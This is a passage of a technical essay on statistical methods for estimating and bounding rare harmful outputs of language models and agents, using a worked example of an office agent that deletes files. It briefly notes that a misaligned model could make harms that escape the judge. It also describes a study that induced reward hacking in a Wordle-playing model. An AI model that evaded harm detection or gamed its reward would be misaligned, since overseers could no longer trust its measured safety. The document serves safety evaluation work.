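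The estimates are unbiased if the automated judge is right, but they are point estimates without an upper bound. The comparison also left out queries for which direct sampling found no harm, and 10,000 direct replies are too few to check rates much below one in 10,000. The estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query but 0.0015 for a rewording of it. The model may be that sensitive to wording, but an evaluator would also get a tiny estimate if the sampler had found only harmful answers that the target almost never gives and had missed the likelier ones.

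Yang and colleagues trained the sampler instead of altering its activations, and tested it on much rarer events. They chose more than 300 events whose true probability they could estimate independently, such as a certain token appearing somewhere in the output. For single-token events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. This is high precision for such rare events, but the result covers only point estimates for events whose probabilities could be checked independently.

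Training the sampler requires a signal that leads it towards harmful outputs before it has produced any. Yang and colleagues argue that this signal can safely favour some harmless outputs, because they only waste samples. It must not leave out any important type of harm, because that brings back the problem of the backups.

### Extrapolating between two models

An evaluator can also use a less safe model without importance weights. Both models score every possible next token, and the evaluator samples from a blend of the two sets of scores. Harm is common when the blend is mostly the less safe model and becomes rarer as the blend approaches the target model. If the logarithm of the harm rate falls along a roughly straight line, the evaluator can measure the rate where harm is common and extend the line to the target.

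On Qwen 3 4B, this extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than direct sampling. It also beat importance sampling. Self-normalizing the weights made importance sampling worse, probably because self-normalized estimates also depend on the weights of harmless outputs, which vary widely when the sampler seldom refuses.

The test measured how well extrapolation could identify, among harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, those it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The result therefore shows that extrapolation ranks requests well, but it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

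Extrapolation gives a point estimate, and the line may not stay straight. If the less safe office agent deletes working files but hardly ever backups, blending it in makes only the harm from deleted working files more common. The estimate would then be about 0.001, which is the target's harm from working files, and would leave out an equal amount from backups.

### Multilevel methods

Multilevel methods break a rare event into a series of less rare steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used one to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive response. The method ran 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the most extreme responses, and generated variations that were at least as extreme. It repeated this until enough responses passed the final threshold, then multiplied the shares that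 passed each step to get the estimate.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. A tenth of each of the first three groups of responses passed its threshold, and 33.5% of the last group passed the fourth. The estimated probability of a response that reaches 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.000335. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one that long.

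The method needs no access to the model's internals and has no weights to clip. It agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared the two. However, the prompts were random strings of tokens chosen with the help of a second, smaller model, and changing that model could change the estimate up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The figures are also point estimates rather than upper bounds.

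*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied the multilevel idea to Wu and Hilton's benchmark, but searched over internal activations instead of inputs. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The multilevel estimates were usually closer to the true probabilities.

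The best-scoring method depended on the penalty for underestimating. Wu and Hilton used a scoring rule that penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by 1.4. The method that tends to overestimate scores best under that rule, and the multilevel method scores best when the penalties are about equal. A tendency to overestimate is useful for safety, but it doesn't provide an upper bound, because nothing limits how often an individual estimate is too low.

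Multilevel methods also depend on the event being reached through intermediate steps. A response has to reach 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000, but an agent may delete a crucial folder without doing anything slightly harmful first. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* warns that splitting methods, like importance sampling, can miss a route to failure without anyone noticing.

### Weighted ensembles

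In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled only from the target but spent more computation on partial outputs that seemed likely to end in harm. The method starts N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N. After every few tokens, it groups them by how likely harm seems. It then copies or drops outputs until each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. The estimate is the total weight of the outputs that end up harmful.

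Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though poor grouping adds variance. Because the weights always sum to 1, no output, however long, can have a weight above about B/N when there are B groups. With ten groups, a harmful output that the method misclassified as harmless would count at most ten times as much as in direct sampling.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimates become normally distributed as N grows, which allows an approximate margin of error. The method doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound. The bounds for independent records don't apply because copied outputs share their opening words.

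The method gave modest gains when Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best versions needed half as many outputs as direct sampling to reach the same precision. Grouping by toxicity score alone made the method less precise than direct sampling.

On StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average error was 14%, 16% and 26% in three categories, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. This comparison is weak evidence about either method because, in two of the categories, the supposedly less safe sampler produced harmful responses less often than the target. The true rates, between 0.25% and 3.8%, were also high enough that direct sampling with the same budget would have had typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%.

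A better argument for weighted ensembles is that their estimates were more accurate when Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of harm after sampling. They lowered the toxicity score at which an output counted as harmful, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000, and reused the old outputs. Angell and colleagues' method then gave an estimate 58% too low, because its sampler concentrated on the more extreme stories. Three of the four weighted ensembles were within about 2% of the true rate, and the fourth was 14% too high. Reusing outputs from a specialized sampler may therefore underestimate harm if an evaluator later broadens the definition.

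### Defensive mixtures

There is a simple way to limit the damage from a bad sampler. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing some of the sample from the target itself. For each output, the evaluator picks the target with probability α and the less safe model, g, otherwise. The chosen model writes the whole output. The sampling probability is then

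μ = απ + (1 − α)g,

and since μ is at least απ, every weight is at most 1/α:

w = π / (απ + (1 − α)g) ≤ 1/α.

If half the outputs come from the target, no weight can exceed 2, so clipping at 2 causes no bias and leaves no missing mass. The evaluator has to compute each output's probability under both models and use the mixture formula, regardless of which model produced the output. Dividing by g alone for the less safe model's outputs would allow huge weights again. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) adds that taking a fixed number of outputs from each model is at least as precise as choosing a model at random for each output.

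For the reckless agent that seldom deletes backups, taking half the outputs from the target cuts the standard error from 0.0071 to 0.0005, the same as with direct sampling. The chance of missing every harmful backup deletion in 10,000 outputs falls from 98% to under 1%. For the reckless agent that deletes both kinds of file, the standard error stays at about 0.0002.

The average squared weighted harm label is at most 1/α times its value under direct sampling, and at most 1/(1 − α) times its value with the less safe model alone. With α at one half, the evaluator therefore needs at most about twice as many outputs as with the better of those two methods, unless that method is nearly perfect. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* warns that a defensive mixture can have a much larger variance than a nearly perfect sampler.

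As α approaches 1, the method becomes direct sampling and the benefit of the less safe model disappears, as *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses the choice of defensive share when the sampler is learned from data. As the defensive share grows, one term in the error bound shrinks and another increases, so a more accurate sampler calls for a smaller share.

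The cap of 1/α depends on mixing whole outputs. Angell and colleagues mix token by token, averaging the two models' probabilities at every step. Each token's ratio is then at most 1/α, but the ratios multiply, so the cap for an output of T tokens is (1/α)^T. For 100 tokens, that is about 10³⁰ with α at 0.5 and about 38,000 with α at 0.9, compared with 1.1 for mixing whole outputs at α = 0.9. Token-by-token mixing keeps every weight finite, but for long outputs the cap is too high to be useful.

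### Why a better estimate may not give a better upper bound

An evaluator can apply the confidence bounds for logged data to the weights from a defensive mixture. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does something similar for control systems. It limits the weights by mixing ordinary sampling with sampling aimed at likely failures, and derives an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence.

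For the office agent, 10,000 outputs, half from the target and half from the reckless agent that deletes both kinds of file, give an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.0044 at 95% confidence. The same formula gives 0.0043 for 10,000 outputs from the target alone, although the mixture's standard error is less than half as large. The best bound from the old log using this formula was 0.015. Fresh data therefore make the bound much tighter, but at this sample size, drawing half of them from the less safe model doesn't improve it further.

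The reason is that the bound has to allow for harmful outputs that aren't in the sample, and these could have the largest possible weight. Suppose none of the 10,000 outputs were harmful. With direct sampling, the 95% upper bound would be 0.0003. With the half-and-half mixture, it would be 0.0006, the same as the bound from the 5,000 target outputs alone.

Without an extra assumption, no sampler can show that harm is rare using far fewer outputs than direct sampling needs. Since the weights average 1, the sampler must produce some outputs no more often than the target does. If the harmful outputs could be among these, 10,000 outputs from the sampler are at least as likely to miss them as 10,000 from the target. Showing with 95% confidence that a model does harm less than once in a million outputs therefore takes about three million harmless outputs, even if a good sampler could estimate the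 rate from a few hundred.

The extra assumption has to limit where harm can occur. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) assumes that making any input more extreme never turns a failure back into a success. The evaluator can then draw one region that contains every failure and another that contains only failures. Estimating the probability of each region gives an upper and a lower limit on the probability of failure. The assumption is plausible for a braking system, where a shorter gap to the car ahead is never safer. Written replies have no such natural order, and changing one word can make a harmless instruction dangerous or the reverse.

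## Checks before trusting the number

The upper bound on harm assumes that the log contains the right action probabilities, the harm labels are correct, and users after release resemble the users in the log. Clipping can't guarantee any of these assumptions. If one is false, the bound can fall below the true harm rate, even if the log is longer.

| What goes wrong | Symptom | Effect on the bound | Test |
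|---|---|---|---|
| The log overstates the probability of risky actions | Risky actions occur less often than the recorded probabilities imply | Too low if the evaluator calculates the missing mass from the probabilities | Count each action |
| The log understates the probability of common, safe actions | Those actions occur more often than the recorded probabilities imply | Too low if the evaluator estimates the missing mass from the log | Count each action |
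| The judge misses harms | People find harm in records that the judge passed | Too low | Run the judge on known harms of each kind |
| The judge raises false alarms | People find no harm in flagged records | Too high | Review flagged records |
| Users send riskier requests after release | New kinds of request, or a different mix | Too low | Compare requests from a limited release with the log |

### Wrong action probabilities

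In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that verifying the logged probabilities was one of the most critical steps in their work on a commercial search engine. The logging probability is the denominator of the weight, so a small error in a probability near zero can cause a large error in the estimate.

If the evaluator uses a wrong value μ̂ in place of the true logging probability μ, the unclipped estimate has a bias that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, derive for rewards. For harm labels it is

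bias = E_π[(μ/μ̂ − 1)·h].

Overstating the logging policy's probability of a harmful action makes the harm estimate too low. Reconstructing probabilities that nobody recorded is risky because it can overstate them. In the recommendation data that Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined, the estimated probabilities were most uncertain for the rarest items.

Sampling settings make it easy to get a language model's probabilities wrong. By default, vLLM, a program for running language models, returns probabilities computed from the model's raw output, according to its *v1 guide*. These are the probabilities before the sampler applies repetition penalties, the temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities) and any cut-offs that remove unlikely tokens. The previous version returned the adjusted probabilities, so a log that spans the upgrade may mix the two. The "processed_logprobs"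 setting makes vLLM return the adjusted values.

Suppose the old office agent ran at a temperature of 0.75, which raises each raw probability to the power 1/0.75 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A deletion probability of 0.0001 then corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.00098. If the log contains the raw values, deletions get a weight of about 10 instead of 100. With M at 10, the calculated missing mass falls from 0.009 to 0.0002, and the upper bound falls from 0.0094 to 0.0006, which is about a quarter of the true harm rate.

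Cut-offs can be worse. If a cut-off had stopped the old agent from ever deleting, the deletion probability in the raw output could still be 0.0001. With M at 100, the evaluator would calculate a missing mass of zero instead of 0.01 and report a bound of 0.0002.

Recomputing the probabilities with different software also introduces errors. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the log probabilities from the program that generated a model's text with those from the program that trained the model, using identical model parameters. They differed little on average, but for a few tokens the gap was close to 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. The gap disappeared when both programs did the same arithmetic in the same order.

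*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that large gaps were much more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. A rounding difference can make the two programs choose different components. The gap in a token's odds was about equally large for likely and unlikely tokens, so the relative error in probability is much larger for unlikely tokens. For example, halving a token's odds lowers a probability of 0.9899 only to 0.98, but lowers 0.0001 to about 0.00005.

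Even the small error can matter. Suppose the log records the probability of reading as 0.98 instead of 0.9899, and everything else is correct. Each read then gets a weight about 1% too large. If the evaluator estimates the missing mass as 1 minus the average clipped weight in the log, the extra weight on reads offsets the weight missing from deletions, so the estimate is too low.

| Recorded probabilities | Bound with calculated missing mass | Bound with missing mass from the log |
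|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0094 | 0.0094 |
| Raw values, temperature ignored | 0.0006 | 0.0220 |
| Reading recorded as 0.98 | 0.0094 | −0.0001 |
| Reading recorded as 0.98 and deleting as 0.001 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 |

The true harm rate is 0.0022 in every row. When the probabilities are correct, the two versions agree on average, so a large difference between them is a warning. The two versions can also agree when both are wrong, as the last row shows.

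Counting actions would catch all three errors. In 10,000 records, the raw values imply about 309 edits and 10 deletions, but the log would contain about 100 and 1. Li, Chen and colleagues compare such counts and also use a second test. For any action with recorded probability p, it averages 1/p over the records where the agent took the action and 1/(1 − p) over the rest:

E[1{action taken}/p + 1{action not taken}/(1 − p)] = 2.

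With the raw values, the average for deletions would be about 1.1. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that such tests catch only some faults. For example, probabilities that are too high for one kind of request and too low for another can still give the right total, so it helps to count within groups of similar requests. A more thorough check is to log the random seed behind each choice, then rerun the choice and see whether it gives the same action.

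The recorded text and the selection of records also need checking. Li, Zhou and Lan recommend passing on the original token IDs, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence. They also warn against selecting responses by their outcome. If a logging system dropped sessions that crashed, and harmful deletions often caused crashes, the estimate of harm would be too low even if the recorded probabilities were correct.

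The target policy's probabilities need the same care. They should come from the software and settings that will serve the new model.

### Harms that the judge misses

When a language model labels the outcomes, the evaluator measures the rate of flagged outcomes instead of the harm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relationship between the two. If the judge flags a share s of harmful outcomes and a share f of harmless ones, then

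flagged rate = s·R + f·(1 − R).

According to the paper, judges remain inaccurate even after developers improve their prompts or train them on human labels. A judge that caught 80% of the office agent's harms and raised no false alarms would give a rate of 0.0018 instead of the true 0.0022. If it also flagged 1% of harmless outcomes, the rate would be 0.0117, more than five times the true rate.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) solve the equation for R and estimate s and f from human-labelled examples. Their confidence interval allows for errors in both estimates. Estimating f is the hard part when harms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.001, its estimate from 1,000 harmless examples has a standard error of 0.001, nearly half the harm rate.

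An upper bound doesn't need f, because false alarms can only raise it. The evaluator can leave them in and correct only for missed harms. Let C_J be the clipped estimate with the judge's labels, and β an upper limit on the share of harms that the judge misses. Then

R(π) ≤ C_J/(1 − β) + m.

The missing mass m needs no correction because every removed action is already counted as harmful. With a million records, no clipping and a judge that misses 20% of harms, the empirical Bernstein bound for the office agent is 0.0037 using the judge's labels. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.0046, slightly above the 0.0043 from perfect labels.

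The judge's miss rate has sampling error. If a judge catches all of 50 known harms, it could still miss up to 5.8% of such harms at 95% confidence. To keep 95% confidence in the final bound, the evaluator can split the permitted 5% error equally between the miss rate and the harm rate. This raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 7.1%.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the judge catches every harmful read and edit but misses 70% of harmful deletions. Deletions cause 14% of the old agent's harm, so the judge misses 10% of the harms in the log. They cause 91% of the new agent's harm, so the judge would miss 64% of the new agent's harms. Correcting an unclipped estimate for a miss rate of 10% would give 0.0009, well under half the true rate, and more records wouldn't fix the error. The evaluator should measure β separately for each kind of action and use the highest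 value, or weight the values by the new policy's mix of harms.

Human review may not find every miss. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

### Users who change after release

The bound applies to the requests in the log. Angell and colleagues tested how much wording matters by having another language model rewrite 309 harmful queries, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated harm probability of 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the most harmful rewrite. The harm rate could therefore change greatly if users phrase their requests differently.

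They also used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If a share F of queries have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

The predictions were accurate, but both groups of queries came from the same source. An attacker would search for queries that the evaluator's sample rarely contains.

An evaluator can adjust the bound for a limited change in the mix of requests. If no kind of request becomes more than K times as common, the harm rate can rise by at most a factor of K, so multiplying the bound by K keeps it valid. If a share ε of requests is entirely new and the rest resemble the log, the bound U becomes (1 − ε)·U + ε. With 1% new requests, the office agent's bound would rise from 0.0094 to 0.0193.

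The evaluator can't get K or ε from the log, because both describe the future. A limited release can show how requests are changing, but attackers may wait until the full release or take time to find a weakness. The evaluator should state which users the bound covers and test deliberate attacks separately.

### Choosing among several policies

Clipped estimates become more dangerous when an evaluator uses them to choose a policy. A policy that always deletes has a true harm rate of 0.2, but clipping at 10 lowers the weight on each deletion from 10,000 to 10, so the estimate averages 0.0002, which is lower than the office agent's 0.000394.

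| Policy | True harm rate | Clipped estimate, M = 10 | Missing mass | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New office agent | 0.0022 | 0.000394 | 0.009 | 0.0094 |
| Always edits | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.9 | 0.9002 |
| Always deletes | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.999 | 0.9992 |

The clipped estimate can't distinguish always editing from always deleting, although deleting is 100 times more harmful. In 82% of 10,000-record logs, the estimate for always deleting would be zero. A training algorithm that minimized the clipped estimate would tend to favor actions that rarely appear in the log. The upper bounds correctly rank the new office agent as safer than always deleting, because they count the missing mass as harm.

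An evaluator who ranks policies by their upper bounds can still choose one whose bound is too low by chance. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of falling below the true harm rate. If 100 policies were all slightly too harmful and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one bound fell below its true rate could be as high as 99.4%. The evaluator would then tend to release a policy whose bound was too low. Policies tested on the same log have related errors, which lowers this chance by an unknown amount.

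The standard correction is to divide the permitted error among the candidate policies, as when trying several thresholds. With k policies, each bound is allowed an error of 0.05/k, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, however their errors are related. In the empirical Bernstein bound, log(2/δ) becomes log(2k/δ), which grows slowly with k. For the office agent with 10,000 records and M at 5, the bound rises from 0.015 for one policy to 0.021 for 100 and 0.032 for a million.

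The count must cover every policy on the list, including those the evaluator rejected, and the list must be complete before anyone sees the harm labels. If developers use the results to design the next policy, or train a policy on the log, they are in effect searching a much larger set of policies, so they need fresh records for the final bound.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (August 2026) contains an example of a lucky result. The study trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to play Wordle, a word-guessing game. The aim was to get examples of reward hacking, where a model raises a flawed score while its real performance gets worse. One candidate passed the test because its real performance had apparently dropped by 0.051. Two repetitions of the same training recipe, measured more precisely, gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew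 the result.

### Effective sample size

Evaluators often check coverage with the effective sample size, the number of unweighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is n, the number of records. If one weight is far larger than all the others, it is close to 1. The office agent's weights have an average of 1 and an average square of 2.14, so the effective sample size is n/2.14, or about 47% of the records. For a log of 10,000 records, that is about 4,700, which looks large enough.

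This figure is misleading because it mostly reflects harmless reads and edits. To measure the information about harm, we can put the weighted harm labels into the same formula and replace both sums with their expected values:

n_harm = n·R² / E_μ[w²·h].

For the office agent this is 10,000 × 0.002194² / 0.2006, or about 0.24. The log gives about as much information about the harm rate as a quarter of one harmful outcome, while running the new agent directly on 10,000 requests would produce about 22 harmful outcomes. The standard error is roughly R/√n_harm, which is again about twice the harm rate.

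An evaluator can't calculate the 0.24 from a single log. Any log with a harmful record gives a value of at least 1, and the median log, with two harmful reads, gives 2. Adding one harmful deletion to that log would lower the value to 1.04, even though the log would then contain more information about deletions. The overall figure has the same flaw, since it is about 86% instead of 47% in the 37% of logs with no deletions. Counting the records of each action that the new policy favours is more informative, and here it would show about one deletion.

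Clipping can make the effective sample size look even better. XTuner, a library for training language models, computes it after clipping every weight to a chosen range. With a range of 0.5 to 2, one of the examples in its code, the office agent would score 99%. An evaluator should also check the share of weights above the upper limit, which the library reports.

No single cut-off makes the overall effective sample size a safe check. Li, Zhou and Lan found that one importance-weighted training run began to go wrong when its effective sample size fell below one half. The Wordle study set its minimum at 5% before seeing the results. The office agent's 47% is well above that minimum, yet its log contains almost no information about deletions.

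The Wordle study shows both the use and the limits of the measure. It used 2,000 logged games from one policy, which chose a random word 15% of the time, to compute self-normalized, unclipped estimates of other policies' average scores on the flawed measure.

| Policy | Effective sample size, share of games | Estimated score | Score when run directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harmless change | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
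| Worse at the game | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better at the game | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild reward hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solved more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe reward hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Where coverage was good, the estimates were accurate. The effective sample size rounded to 0.00 for all three reward-hacking policies, so the log could not support their estimates, even though one happened to be right. But the policy that had improved also failed the 5% limit, and the policy that had got worse passed it. A low effective sample size therefore shows that a policy has moved away from the log, but doesn't show whether it has become harmful.

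The Wordle study also measured how often each policy chose words that the logging policy picked only through random exploration, which is loosely related to the missing mass. The share was at most 5% for the harmless and improved policies, 12% for the worse one, and 15–16% for the three hackers. This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from one random seed. The author also trained the hackers to imitate a scripted player, because seven attempts to produce hacking through ordinary training had failed. Hacking that arises naturally might stay closer to familiar words.

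### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell how much observed harm, missing mass and sampling error each contribute to the bound. These entries would be enough for the office agent. They use the average values for a log of 10,000 records.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome coding | 1 if the request led to harm, 0 otherwise |
| Threshold M | 5, chosen from the action probabilities before reading any harm labels |
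| Clipped estimate | 0.0003, which is too low on average |
| Missing mass | 0.0095, calculated from the two policies' probabilities |
| Upper bound | 0.015, by empirical Bernstein |
| Confidence level | 95%, with one policy tested |
| Action probabilities | Recorded at sampling, after all settings; action counts agree |
| Harm labels | Assumed correct; no allowance for missed harms |
| Users covered | The same mix of requests as in the log; no allowance for new attacks |
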